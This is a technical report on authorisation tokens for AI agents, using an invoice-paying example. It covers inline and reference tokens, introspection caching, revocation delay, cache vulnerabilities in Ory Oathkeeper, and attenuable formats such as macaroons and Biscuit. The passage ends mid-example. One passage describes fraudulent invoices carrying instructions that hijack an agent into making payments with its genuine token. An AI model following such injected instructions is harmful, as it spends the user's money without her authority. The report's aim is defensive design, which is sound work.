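# Inline and reference-based authorisation tokens for AI agents: how fast access can be revoked, and what fails when the policy service is down

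## What does an agent's token tell the service it calls?

An authorisation token is data that a program sends with a request as evidence that someone has allowed it to make that request. Web and phone apps have used such tokens for years. For example, a photo-printing site can use one to fetch a customer's pictures from a photo-storage site without learning her password. AI agents now use them too. In this report, an AI agent is software in which a language model chooses which outside tools to call, and in what order, to reach a goal that a person has set. The service behind each tool must allow or refuse every call, and it relies mostly on the token to decide.

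An agent's token can be inline or reference-based. An inline token contains the agent's permissions and a signature, so the service can check it without contacting another server. A reference token points to a server where the service must look up the permissions and their current status. An inline token still works when that server is down, but it also still works after someone has revoked the agent's access. A reference token lets the service block an agent on its next call after its access is revoked, provided the server responds. Hybrid designs give up some of one advantage to gain some of the other.

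### The parties to one call

Suppose a company's finance manager lets agents pay invoices from approved suppliers, up to $500 per payment. Each payment involves five roles. The user is the manager, whose authority is being used. The agent acts for her. The issuer is the server that grants tokens and can revoke them. The enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the payment system, receives the agent's call and allows or refuses it. The policy service is whatever system must respond at call time before the enforcement point can act on a reference token. It may be the issuer, a separate policy engine or a database of revoked tokens.

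OAuth 2.0, the standard framework for delegated access on the web, defines four of these parties under other names. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, calls the user the resource owner, the agent the client, the issuer the authorization server and the enforcement point the resource server. The policy service has no role of its own because the specification doesn't cover communication between the issuer and the enforcement point. Agents fit this scheme fairly well. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as another client application, and favours separating the component that intercepts a call from the one that decides whether to allow it.

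To set up a payment, the manager logs in at the issuer and approves the agent's authority. The agent proves its own identity to the issuer and receives an access token, often with a refresh token, a second credential that the agent can use only at the issuer, to get a new access token when the old one expires. The agent reads an invoice for $340, its model decides to call the payment tool, and the agent sends the call with the access token attached. The enforcement point must check that the issuer granted this token, that the grant still stands, and that it covers $340 to this supplier. If so, the payment goes through. The agent doesn't need to understand the token, which in Hardt's scheme is usually opaque to the client.

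### One authority in two forms

Hardt allowed for both kinds of token from the start: a string that identifies an authorisation held elsewhere, or a string that contains the authorisation and a signature. Here is the manager's grant in the inline form, after decoding and without its signature:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "finance-manager-12",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-0417" },
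  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "jti": "tok-8f2a61",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "actions": ["read_invoice", "pay_invoice"],
    "maxAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" },
    "payees": ["S-1041", "S-2207", "S-3318"]
  }]
}
```

This information is usually carried in a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields called claims. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* standardised its use for OAuth. The claims above name the issuer, the user, the agent acting for her, the service that should accept the token and the token's serial number. The issue and expiry times are in seconds, and the token expires 300 seconds after it is issued.

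The last block states what the agent is allowed to do, including which tools it may call. Its pattern comes from *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell. They added a structured field to OAuth because the older "scope" parameter suits coarse permissions, such as read access to a profile, but cannot express a transfer of a given sum to a given merchant. Their example is one payment of €123.50 to one payee. The payment service would define its own fields for a maximum amount and a list of payees, as in the manager's grant.

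And here is the same grant as a reference token:

```
q7Vn2cT0xKfL4sYh9RbE1w
```

The agent carries only this random string, and the issuer keeps a record under it with the same contents as the block above. When the enforcement point asks about the string, through an OAuth protocol called token introspection, the issuer sends those contents back. Lodderstedt and colleagues show the same payment authority as JWT claims and as an introspection response, and the two match almost field for field. The response has one line that the JWT lacks, `"active": true`, which the issuer adds when the enforcement point asks. A similar line in a signed token would be no help, because it would date from the moment of signing.

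The signature makes the offline check possible. The issuer computes it from the claims with a private key, and the enforcement point verifies it with the matching public key, which it obtained beforehand. If anyone changes 500 to 5,000, verification fails. A valid signature therefore shows who wrote the claims and that nobody has altered them, but not whether the issuer would still write them today. If the enforcement point shares no information with other systems, only the expiry time limits how long it accepts the token. The OAuth guide *Revoking Access* states that the operator can refuse to renew the application's tokens but must then wait for the outstanding ones to expire.

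Tokens of either form are commonly bearer tokens, which anyone holding the string can use. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, uses bearer tokens in its minimal version for simplicity, and notes that other variants bind a token to a cryptographic key, which makes a stolen copy harder to reuse. Key binding does not help when an agent still holds its own key and token after the manager has revoked them.

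### Format and checking are separate choices

A service can introspect a JWT instead of checking it offline, although people easily treat "JWT" as meaning offline checking and "introspection" as meaning opaque strings. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes these two pairings: self-contained tokens that need no further contact with the issuer, and handles that need a request on every call. It also notes that other options exist, which readers tend to overlook.

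*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a protocol that works whether or not the token carries its own data. An enforcement point may send a signed JWT to the issuer without parsing it; the issuer parses it, validates the signature, checks for revocation and returns the contents. Connect2id's *Implementing OAuth 2.0 access tokens* describes the company's OAuth server, which at first issued only tokens that applications verified by a web call. It later added signed tokens for applications "further afield", and those applications can still send a signed token to the server for verification. Connect2id calls the result a hybrid access token.

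An enforcement point can check a signed token offline, but it does not have to. The manager's gateway could check a JWT offline when an agent reads an invoice, then introspect the same JWT before money moves. A reference token always needs either a lookup or a remembered answer to an earlier lookup, because it is a random string that means nothing without the record behind it. "Inline" and "reference" therefore describe what a token holds, not how recently anyone checked it.

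### Status, policy and facts

Staleness is the age of the information an enforcement point uses to make a decision. A token provides several pieces of that information, each with its own age.

If agent 0417 starts behaving oddly and the manager revokes its token, the token's status changes. If she instead lowers the payment limit from $500 to $100, every token remains valid but the text of the policy changes. If the company removes a supplier from its approved list, or the agents spend the last of the month's budget, the tokens remain valid and the policy's text stays the same, but a payment that was allowed an hour ago no longer is, because the facts the policy refers to have changed.

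| What can go stale | Inline token, checked offline | Reference token, looked up at every call |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the token | Frozen at issue | Current |
| Text of the policy | Frozen at issue | Current if the policy service applies today's policy; frozen if it returns terms stored at issue |
| Facts the policy refers to | Frozen if the token lists them; otherwise as fresh as the enforcement point's own data | As fresh as the data the policy service consults |

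The entries for facts depend on how the issuer words the token. The inline token above lists three supplier numbers, so it fixes the approved list as well as the limit. If the issuer had written only that the payee must be an approved supplier, the gateway would have to check the supplier list, and the token would be inline for the $500 limit but in effect a reference for the suppliers. Some facts change too often to be useful inline. In *AgentCap* (2026), an authorisation design for language-model agents, the signed token states an initial budget of calls, while the gateway keeps the remaining budget, which changes each time the agent makes a call.

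A reference token can still give a service outdated limits if the issuer doesn't reread the policy when the service checks the token. Richer requires the issuer to run every applicable check on the token's state, and lists expiry, revocation and signature among them, but the list doesn't include rereading the company's payment policy. An issuer that recorded "$500" at the time of the grant can therefore keep returning "$500", next to `"active": true`, after the manager has lowered the limit.

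A recently checked status can rest on out-of-date evidence. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for verifying who may commit an organisation to a transaction, therefore uses two tests. One compares the age of a cached status snapshot with a limit. The other compares the age of each piece of underlying evidence, such as a sanctions check or a licence, with its own limit. Both tests must pass before the transaction goes ahead.

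How long a copy stays safe to use depends on how fast the original changes. *RTS-ABAC* (2026), an access-control design for electrical substations, sorts policies on this basis. The enforcement point can cache a decision if the policy depends on no changing attribute. Otherwise, the decision should stay valid only for a time that matches the attribute's rate of change. By that standard, a fixed cap on each payment is well suited to caching, supplier approval less so, and a remaining budget hardly at all. However, this sorting considers only changes in attributes, and a manager can also rewrite the rules themselves, including the most static ones.

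*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested what happens in multi-agent systems when a policy changes but a cached copy is still used. Acting on the cached copy violated the current policy in 120 of 240 evaluations, and rereading the policy first cut that to 1 of 240. The rate of exactly half looks like a product of the test design, so the drop is more informative than the rate. Acting on the cached copy also produced none of the 120 actions that the current policy called for, while rereading produced all of them. The experiment covered cached policies in general, and an inline token is one kind of cached policy.

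### The invoice agents in numbers

The drawbacks of each design depend on rates and intervals, so this example uses made-up figures for the company. They are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Setting | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Agents paying invoices | 1,000 |
| Calls per agent | 5 a second |
| Authority | Payments up to $500, approved suppliers only |
| Token lifetime | 5 minutes |
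| Introspection cache | 30 seconds |
| Revocation feed | Polled every 10 seconds |

The fleet makes 5,000 calls a second, and a single agent can make 1,500 calls on one token before it expires. The three time settings belong to alternative designs. The token lifetime applies when the gateway checks an inline token offline. The introspection cache applies when the gateway queries the issuer about a token and reuses the answer for up to 30 seconds. This avoids most queries to the issuer but, as Richer points out, a revoked token can still work during that time. The revocation feed is a signed list of withdrawn tokens. A gateway that checks inline tokens offline can fetch the list periodically and compare each token's serial number against it.

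### Why agents sharpen the choice

None of this is specific to AI, and OAuth's designers described the trade-off years before language models were given payment tools. Agents make both sides of it matter more, beginning with speed. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction from an analyst into hundreds of calls within seconds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives a general formula in which, if only time limits a token, exposure after revocation grows with the call rate multiplied by the token lifetime. An invoice agent can make 1,500 calls in five minutes of leftover access, while the same five minutes matters little when a person is clicking through an app.

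Agents also run unattended. South describes one that onboards a new employee over days or weeks, long after the person who started it has logged off. A short-lived token would expire before the task ends, so the agent must either renew it repeatedly, depending on the issuer each time, or hold a long-lived credential. The agent may also delegate part of its authority to other agents, and South considers revocation down a chain of delegations largely unsolved.

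An agent can also be hijacked through the invoices its model reads, because a fraudulent invoice can include instructions aimed at the model. If the model follows them, the resulting call comes from the right agent with a genuine token. Binding the token to a key does not help either, because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes, it does not prove that the model picked the tool for an authorised purpose. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026), which studied attacks on agents that handle approval tokens, concludes that services should not accept a token just because the caller has it, and should tie it to the requester, the resource, the action, the recipient and the purpose. The study bases this advice on attacks that succeeded, and did not test the defences in controlled experiments. In the manager's case, the $500 cap and the supplier list limit what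 a hijacked agent can do under either form of token, as long as the gateway enforces them. Within those limits, the agent can keep paying until her revocation reaches the gateway or the token expires.

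## How does token introspection work, and what does each call then depend on?

OAuth 2.0 did not define how a service should check a token's state, so companies used shared databases, private messaging between their servers, or tokens that carried their own data. In October 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published RFC 7662, edited by Richer, which defines a common method called token introspection.

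### The request and the response

When agent 0417 tries to pay the $340 invoice with a reference token, the gateway sends the issuer an HTTP POST request:

```
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Bearer gw-51c09e7ab2

token=q7Vn2cT0xKfL4sYh9RbE1w&token_type_hint=access_token
```

The last line contains the agent's token, which is the only required parameter, and an optional hint about its type. If the hint is wrong, the issuer must search its other token types too. POST keeps the token in the request body. GET puts parameters in the web address, which servers tend to log, so an issuer may refuse GET requests to keep working tokens out of logs.

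The `Authorization` line contains the gateway's own credential. If the issuer answered anyone, an attacker could submit guessed tokens until one was valid. Richer therefore requires callers to authenticate, but leaves the method open. Kent (2015) pointed out this gap in *review of draft-ietf-oauth-introspection-09*, written for the IETF's security directorate. The published version still has no standard method, so each gateway needs the kind of credential its issuer has chosen.

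The issuer replies with a JSON object that contains `"active": true` and, for this token, the terms of the manager's grant. The standard requires only `active`, so an issuer could comply without returning the scope, the expiry time or the $500 limit. The people who run the gateway and the issuer therefore have to agree on the other fields beforehand. The gateway must still compare $340 with the limit and the payee with the list, because a token can be active even when the payment is forbidden.

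The issuer may give two services different responses about the same token. It could show a reporting tool only `read_invoice` and the payment gateway both actions, so that neither receives more information about the company's systems than it needs. It could also give each service a different identifier for the manager. Each introspection response is therefore specific to the service that requested it, which matters when someone stores the response for reuse.

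### What "active" means

Each issuer decides what counts as an "active" token, but it must still run every check that applies to its tokens. Richer lists checks for expiry, revocation and the signature. If a token has a start date, the issuer must also check that the date has passed, and if only certain services may accept the token, it must check that the calling service is one of them.

If an issuer skips one of these checks, the gateway can make a wrong decision and cannot detect the mistake. Kent wanted firmer wording. The draft introduced its list of checks with "For instance", and he argued that each item already began with "If the token", which was enough of a caveat. The final text requires all applicable checks, but it keeps "for instance" and lets the issuer decide which ones apply.

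For an inactive token, the response is `{"active": false}`. The gateway gets this answer if the token has expired, the manager has revoked it, it never existed, or the gateway has no right to ask about it. Richer does not treat any of these as an error and advises issuers to give no reason, because a reason would reveal the issuer's internal state to a third party. For example, a dishonest service holding a stolen string could find out whether it had once been a genuine token.

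An unattended agent should fetch a new token and carry on if its old one has expired, but stop if the manager has withdrawn its authority. The gateway cannot tell the agent which case applies. In practice, the agent will probably try its refresh token, and only then find out from the issuer whether the grant still stands.

### Signed responses

An ordinary introspection response is plain JSON. The encrypted connection protects it in transit, but the copy the gateway stores contains no proof that the issuer wrote it. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Response for OAuth Token Introspection* (Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov, 2025; RFC 9701) adds a signed version for cases where the issuer accepts liability for its answer, such as when a service uses verified personal data to create certificates for legally recognised electronic signatures.

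The gateway uses a request header to ask for the signed version. The issuer then wraps the usual response in a JWT that names the issuer, the service receiving the response and the time it was issued. If a payment is later disputed, the company could use a stored copy to show that the issuer had reported the token as active at a given second. The timestamp lets the gateway measure the response's age, but the signature does not make the response more current.

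A signed response looks similar to an inline access token, so an attacker might try to pass one off as the other. In RFC 9701, Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov therefore give the response a distinct type label and advise leaving the usual subject and expiry fields out of its outer layer. RFC 9701 also requires the issuer to identify the calling service and refuse anonymous requests, whereas RFC 7662 lets a service authorise its request with a token that does not identify it.

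They also warn that introspection in general carries a privacy risk, because each query lets the issuer see when the agent, and perhaps the user, is using the service. Where that is unacceptable, they advise putting the data in the access token itself. Privacy is therefore a reason to use inline tokens, separate from any concern about outages.

### What has to work for one check

Several things have to work before the gateway can act on a single introspection request.

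| What must work | What the gateway gets if it fails |
|---|---|
| The network and the encrypted connection to the issuer | No connection, or a timeout |
| The introspection endpoint | A timeout or a server error |
| The issuer's token records | A server error, or `"active": false` for a good token if a record is missing |
| The gateway's own credential | HTTP status 401 |

When an issuer receives a JWT for introspection, it can read the permissions from the token, but it still has to check its records to see whether the manager has revoked the token.

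A 401 response means the authorisation server rejected the gateway's credential, not the agent's token. If that credential expires, all 1,000 agents lose access at once, even though their tokens are still valid. Gateway software that treats anything other than `"active": true` as a bad token will log thousands of invalid tokens, and investigators will start by checking the tokens instead of the gateway's credential.

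Richer specifies the response for an inactive token and for a caller with bad credentials, but not what the gateway should do with the agent's payment when the endpoint is unreachable. The nearest rule is that an issuer that is running but lacks the extra information it needs to judge a token should report the token as inactive. When no answer arrives, the company has to choose between refusing payments and letting some through unchecked, and either choice has drawbacks.

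### How the caching rules came about

An early draft of the standard let services cache the issuer's answers and told issuers to control this with HTTP caching headers. Thomas Broyer, who was running his own introspection server, objected that those headers would hardly help, since most introspection requests use POST. He suggested that the service store answers itself for a short time, and that an issuer could send status 429 ("too many requests") to a service that repeatedly queried the same token.

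Richer (2014) agreed on the working group's mailing list to drop the HTTP language. He had written a deployment profile that let a service cache an answer for up to half the token's lifetime, which would be 150 seconds for the invoice agents. The standard contains no such figure. Broyer had argued against recommending one because people would follow it without considering how sensitive their own data was. For very sensitive data, he suggested caching answers very briefly, or only merging simultaneous queries about the same token. For nearly public data, he thought a service could reasonably accept older answers to respond faster.

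Operators who cache introspection responses have to weigh the load on the issuer against how long a revoked token keeps working, considering how sensitive the service is and how likely a revocation is. They may also turn caching off.

The only firm limit on caching came from Kent's review. He proposed that if a response includes the token's expiry time (`exp`), the service must not cache the response beyond that time, and the final text contains this rule in nearly his words. But `exp` is optional, and if the issuer leaves it out, the protocol sets no upper limit on how long the response can be cached. This may be why Richer's own profile made the field compulsory.

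When the introspection response includes `exp`, the worst-case revocation delay for a cached answer is close to that of an inline token. A gateway that introspects the token on an agent's first call and caches the answer until expiry will detect a revocation made before that call but miss any made afterwards.

### How much load a cache removes

The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent makes calls at random moments, at an average rate of *r* per second, and the gateway keeps each answer for *C* seconds. The first call triggers a query. For the next *C* seconds the gateway uses the stored answer. Once that runs out, the gateway waits for the agent's next call, which arrives after 1/*r* seconds on average, and then sends another query. One query therefore covers an average of *C* + 1/*r* seconds, so for each token at each service:

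queries per second = 1 / (*C* + 1/*r*)

An invoice agent makes 5 calls a second, so the time between calls, 1/*r*, is 0.2 seconds. With a 30-second cache, the gateway sends one query per agent every 30.2 seconds. For 1,000 agents, that is about 33 queries a second, compared with 5,000 without a cache. However, the gateway may act on an answer up to 30 seconds old.

| Cache time | Queries a second for 1,000 agents | Greatest age of a cached answer |
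|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | No cached answers |
| 1 second | 833 | 1 second |
| 5 seconds | 192 | 5 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 33 | 30 seconds |
| 150 seconds | 7 | 150 seconds |

Caching each answer for one second removes five-sixths of the load. Raising the cache time from 30 seconds to 150 saves only another 26 queries a second and makes the oldest answers five times as old. A company that can handle 192 queries a second has little reason to accept answers up to 30 seconds old for payments.

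The formula also shows that a cache helps least when an agent calls infrequently. If an agent makes one call a minute, a 30-second cache saves only a third of the queries, because the stored answer has usually expired by the next call. A cache saves far more queries for agents that call often, but those agents also make the most calls on each out-of-date answer.

These averages assume that the gateway has one shared cache. If the company runs ten copies of the gateway, each with its own cache, and spreads calls evenly among them, each copy receives a call from a given agent only once every two seconds on average. Each copy then sends a query about that agent every 32 seconds, and the total rises from 33 to about 313 queries a second. Queries can also come in bursts. If all 1,000 agents start at the same moment, nearly all of their first queries reach the issuer within a second, and a similar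 burst follows about 30 seconds later. Randomly varying the cache time by a few seconds would spread these queries out.

Caching also hides an agent's call rate from the issuer. If a faulty agent speeds up from 5 calls a second to 500, the gateway still queries the issuer about once every 30 seconds, so operators have to monitor the call rate at the gateway instead.

### A valid answer reused for the wrong request

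A cache can create risks besides old information. Ory Oathkeeper is an open-source proxy that checks web requests against access rules, much as the invoice company's gateway does. In 2021 its maintainers disclosed a fault in how it cached introspection answers (advisory GHSA-qvp4-rpmr-xwrr). NVD's *CVE-2021-32701 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains how the fault worked.

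A client used a token with permission `foo` on an endpoint that required `foo`. Oathkeeper introspected the token, accepted it and stored the answer. The client then sent the same token to an endpoint that required `bar`. If the stored answer was still valid, Oathkeeper checked only that the token had not expired, and let the request through even if the token lacked `bar`. In the invoice company, an agent with permission only to read invoices could have read one and then, within 30 seconds, paid an invoice.

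Oathkeeper could reuse a recent, accurate stored answer for a request that needed a different permission, so a shorter cache lifetime would have reduced the exposure without eliminating it. Richer's rule against caching past expiry would not have helped either, since expiry was the only thing Oathkeeper checked. The cache was off by default, so the fault affected only installations that had turned it on. OSV's *GHSA-qvp4-rpmr-xwrr* (2021), a copy of the advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the fault's severity at 7.5 out of 10. The maintainers blamed the oversight mainly on their own review, in which they had not asked the contributor of the caching code for adequate tests.

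A related fault in the same cache became known five years later. NVD's *CVE-2026-33496 Detail* says that versions before 26.2.0 did not record which introspection server had approved a token. An attacker could use a token legitimately under a rule that relied on one server, then reuse it under a rule that relied on another server, which might have rejected it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33496* explains that the attack required caching to be enabled and several introspection servers that accepted different tokens. OSV's *CVE-2026-33496* (2026) rates this fault higher than the earlier one, at 8.1.

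Broyer proposed in 2014 that the standard define what a cache must match before it reuses an answer, but the published RFC does not define this. His proposal required a match on at least the token, and on the service's identifier if the request included one. It would not have prevented the 2021 fault if both endpoints belonged to one service, because the gateway would still have had to check the permissions on every call. The safe practice is to store each answer under the token, the issuer's endpoint and the service that requested it, and to check the stored permissions against every new request.

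### Looking up a token and looking up a policy

The gateway uses introspection to check whether a token is active. The rules for a payment may be stored elsewhere under their own reference, and the gateway may have to fetch them separately. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such arrangement for AI agents. This early draft, by engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, has no formal standing at the IETF.

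Under their proposal, an agent that requests a token also proposes the rules it will work under. It writes them in Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine called Open Policy Agent. The manager's $500 limit might look like this:

```
package agent

default allow = false

allow if {
  input.action == "pay_invoice"
  input.amount <= 500
}
```

The issuer checks that the policy is valid and safe to run, and that the agent may perform the actions it covers. If the issuer approves, it ties the policy to the token, and the gateway runs each of the agent's calls through a policy engine. The token normally contains the policy's full text, but it can instead contain a `policy_ref`, which has an identifier for the policy and, optionally, a version number, a web address for the text and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and it changes if even one character of the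 text does.

The manager can change the rules for tokens that agents already hold only if those tokens omit the optional hash. Suppose she lowers the limit from $500 to $100. If a token includes a hash of the old policy, the gateway may fetch the new text but must reject it, because Liu and colleagues require the fetched text to match the hash. The gateway can apply the old limit if it still has the old text, or refuse the payment. It cannot apply the new limit until the agent gets a new token. A reference with a hash is called a pinned reference, and it fixes the rules just as an inline policy does.

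Without a hash, the reference is mutable, so the gateway applies whatever text it finds at the address. The $100 limit takes effect at the next fetch, and the agents keep their tokens. In a companion draft by the same group, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the sample token for a shopping agent contains a policy's address and no hash.

| | Inline policy | Pinned reference | Mutable reference |
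|---|---|---|---|
| When a lower limit takes effect | When the agent gets a new token | When the agent gets a new token | At the gateway's next fetch |
| When the gateway must fetch the text | Never | Once, after which it can keep a copy | At every call, or whenever its copy gets too old |
| Who can change the rules for an existing token | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone who can edit the stored policy |

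The last row describes a risk that comes with being able to update the policy. An intruder who can edit the stored policy could raise the limit to $5,000 for every agent at once, and the tokens' signatures would still be valid. An honest administrator could also widen the rules beyond what the user agreed to. The sample token in the companion draft records that the user saw and confirmed the words "Add items under $50 to cart", but it would not show that the policy at the address had since changed to $80. The company can reduce this risk by keeping an outer limit in the signed token, such as the list of permitted actions, and using the stored policy only to narrow it.

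An issuer can revoke a pinned policy even though it cannot amend it. Liu and colleagues require the gateway to refuse further calls if the issuer revokes the policy before the token expires. The gateway cannot detect a revocation from its stored copy of the text, so it has to learn of it through introspection or some other notice. Pinning therefore still leaves the gateway dependent on a status check.

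A gateway can have the current token status but an outdated policy, or the reverse. If it fetches the newest policy but never introspects the token, it will apply the $100 limit to an agent whose access the manager has revoked entirely, instead of refusing the call. If it introspects on every call but relies on a pinned policy, it will stop the revoked agent at once but let the others keep paying $500. To keep both current, the gateway needs to do both lookups or use an issuer that rereads the policy each time it answers an introspection request.

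Each separate lookup adds something that can fail. Liu and colleagues give a rule that RFC 7662 lacks, at least for the policy engine. If the gateway cannot reach the engine, it must refuse the call. They also allow the gateway to run the engine within its own software, which removes that network connection.

Some companies will use references simply because their policies are too long to fit in a token. Liu and colleagues recommend a 4 KB limit for inline policies, since a token usually travels in an HTTP header and many proxies reject headers that total more than 8 KB. If the gateway can fetch the text once, a company that moves a policy out of the token only because of its length can pin it with a hash and still ensure that nobody can alter the rules unnoticed.

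## How can a token carry its own policy and be enforced offline?

A signed JWT is enough for offline enforcement as long as only one agent uses it. Suppose agent 0417 wants to hand one supplier's invoices to a second agent. It cannot write a smaller limit into its token, because any edit breaks the issuer's signature. It can ask the issuer for a narrower token, which works only while the issuer is up, or pass on its own token with the full $500 authority. Some token formats avoid this choice by supporting attenuation, which lets an agent derive a weaker token from its own, with fewer permissions or a shorter life, without contacting anyone.

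### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, described a bearer token for cloud services that its holder can weaken. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and one short value that serves as the signature. The service that will accept the macaroon computes this value with HMAC, a keyed hash. HMAC turns a key and a message into a fixed-length output. Nobody can compute the output without the key, or work back from the output to the key. In a macaroon, each output becomes the key for the next caveat:

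```
h0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
h1 = HMAC(h0, "amount <= 500")
h2 = HMAC(h1, "payee == S-1041")
```

Suppose the payment gateway gives agent 0417 a macaroon containing the identifier, the $500 caveat and `h1`. To restrict a second agent to one supplier, agent 0417 computes `h2` by running HMAC with `h1` as the key and the new caveat as the message. It then passes the identifier, both caveats and `h2` to the second agent. The gateway knows the root key, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with `h2`, and check the payment against both caveats.

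The second agent can add another caveat in the same way, using `h2` as the key. To remove the supplier caveat, it would need `h1`, which it cannot recover from `h2`. Adding "amount <= 5000" would not give it more authority, because the gateway requires every caveat to hold. However, agent 0417 must keep `h1` to itself. If it also forwards its own macaroon, the second agent can use that one and avoid the supplier caveat.

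A caveat can also require a fresh proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat and consider it their main innovation. One of their examples is a service that checks for revocation. The agent would fetch proof that its authority has not been revoked and send it with the payment, and the gateway would verify the proof without a lookup of its own. The design still depends on a live service, because an agent that could not reach the revocation service could not pay.

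Any service that checks a macaroon needs the root key, and anyone with the root key can create macaroons with no caveats. If the company's payment gateway, its invoice archive and an outside bank all accepted the same macaroon, an intruder at any one could create tokens for all three. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this as a clear disadvantage compared with public-key designs, and say that macaroons' only real advantages over them are efficiency and ease of adoption.

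A service without the root key can still ask the issuer to check a macaroon. In slides on deploying macaroons, Madden (2024) describes token introspection that takes caveats into account. For example, if a holder has added an earlier expiry time, the issuer reports the earlier time. He also lists reasons to avoid macaroons, including the lack of a standard.

### Biscuit

In the open-source format Biscuit, holders can also change a token only by adding restrictions, but Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so a service that can check a token cannot create one. The issuer signs the first block of rules with a private root key. According to the documentation of Biscuit's Rust library, each block's signature covers the block's content and the public key for the next block.

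To add a block, the holder needs the matching private key. RustRepo's *Biscuit is an authentication and authorization token for microservices architectures* reproduces a design proposal in which this key travels with the token. Agent 0417 would use it to sign a new block together with a new public key, then pass on the token with only the newest private key. The second agent could add its own block, but it could not replace agent 0417's block without the key that signed it. An agent can also seal the token to prevent further additions. In the proposal, it does this by signing the whole token with the last private key and then leaving that key out.

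Biscuit's developers also replaced free-form caveats. In Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), they describe a macaroon caveat as basically an array of bytes, for which each user has to design an encoding and a test. Biscuit's rules use a variant of Datalog, a logic language for stating facts and querying them. The first two lines below could be the issuer's, and the last two agent 0417's:

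```
check if action("pay_invoice");
check if amount($a), $a <= 500;

check if payee("S-1041");
check if amount($a), $a <= 100;
```

For each call, the gateway supplies facts such as `amount(80)` and `payee("S-1041")`, and every check must succeed. The gateway can also add its own checks, according to *Auth Biscuit*, the documentation for a Haskell library on Hackage. For example, it could compare the payee with today's list of approved suppliers.

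### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents and builds it from OAuth's existing formats. It is an individual Internet-Draft, submitted by its author and not endorsed by the IETF. Niyikiza, who works at the company Tenuo, posted the current version, 01, on 15 June 2026, and it expires on 17 December 2026.

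An Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT) is a signed JWT that lists tools and the argument values an agent may give them. The manager's grant could look like this, with the key shortened:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "jti": "root-8f2a61",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900,
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "11qY..." } },
  "del_depth": 0,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
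  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "read_invoice": {},
      "pay_invoice": {
        "payee": { "constraint_type": "one_of",
                   "values": ["S-1041", "S-2207", "S-3318"] },
        "amount": { "constraint_type": "range",
                    "min": 0, "min_inclusive": false, "max": 500 },
        "invoice": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" }
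      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `cnf` field contains agent 0417's public key. The two `del_` fields show that this is the root token, the first in its chain, and that agents may extend the chain by at most two more tokens. The format omits the usual `sub` field, so the manager's name does not appear. Niyikiza left the field out because the protocol could not verify it, and suggests that companies add their own claim if they need a readable name.

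The empty braces after `read_invoice` allow any arguments. But once a tool has at least one constraint, the gateway must refuse a call that leaves out a listed argument or includes an unlisted one. The issuer therefore has to list the invoice number, even though any value is allowed. The amount also needs its lower bound, because a payment of minus $1,000 would otherwise satisfy the $500 limit.

The draft defines nine types of constraint, each with a rule for how a derived token may narrow it:

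| Type | The argument must | A derived token may |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | Equal one value | Repeat the same value |
| `range` | Be a number within bounds | Tighten the bounds or pick one number inside them |
| `one_of` | Be on a list | Shorten the list or pick one value from it |
| `not_one_of` | Not be on a list | Exclude more values |
| `contains` | Be an array that includes every listed element | Require more elements |
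| `subset` | Be an array with only listed elements | Shorten the list |
| `wildcard` | Be present, with any value | Use any other constraint |
| `all` | Satisfy every nested constraint | Add constraints, but drop none |
| `any` | Satisfy at least one nested constraint | Drop alternatives, but add none |

Each constraint applies to one argument of one call, so a single AAT cannot allow $500 payments to S-1041 but only $100 payments to S-2207. Biscuit's logic language can express that rule. The AAT restriction lets a gateway compare two tokens without a logic engine. Companies can register further constraint types, but each registration must define a procedure for deciding whether one constraint is at least as strict as another. The procedure must finish in finite time and give the same result in every implementation.

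### Deriving a token and checking a call

Agent 0417 now hands supplier S-1041's smaller invoices to a second agent, 0982, for one minute. The token it derives for 0982 omits the `read_invoice` tool, restricts the payee to S-1041 and lowers the maximum amount to $100. It keeps the invoice wildcard because, when a parent token has constraints for a tool, the derived token must list exactly the same arguments for that tool. If the manager's token had limited only the amount, agent 0417 could not have added a supplier limit.

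It then fills in the remaining fields and signs the result with its own private key:

```
{
  "iss": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jwk-thumbprint:sha-256:KAKn...",
  "jti": "child-3c07d9",
  "iat": 1791363660,
  "exp": 1791363720,
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "rAl9..." } },
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 1,
  "par_hash": "pX3u...",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
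    "tools": {
      "pay_invoice": {
        "payee": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "S-1041" },
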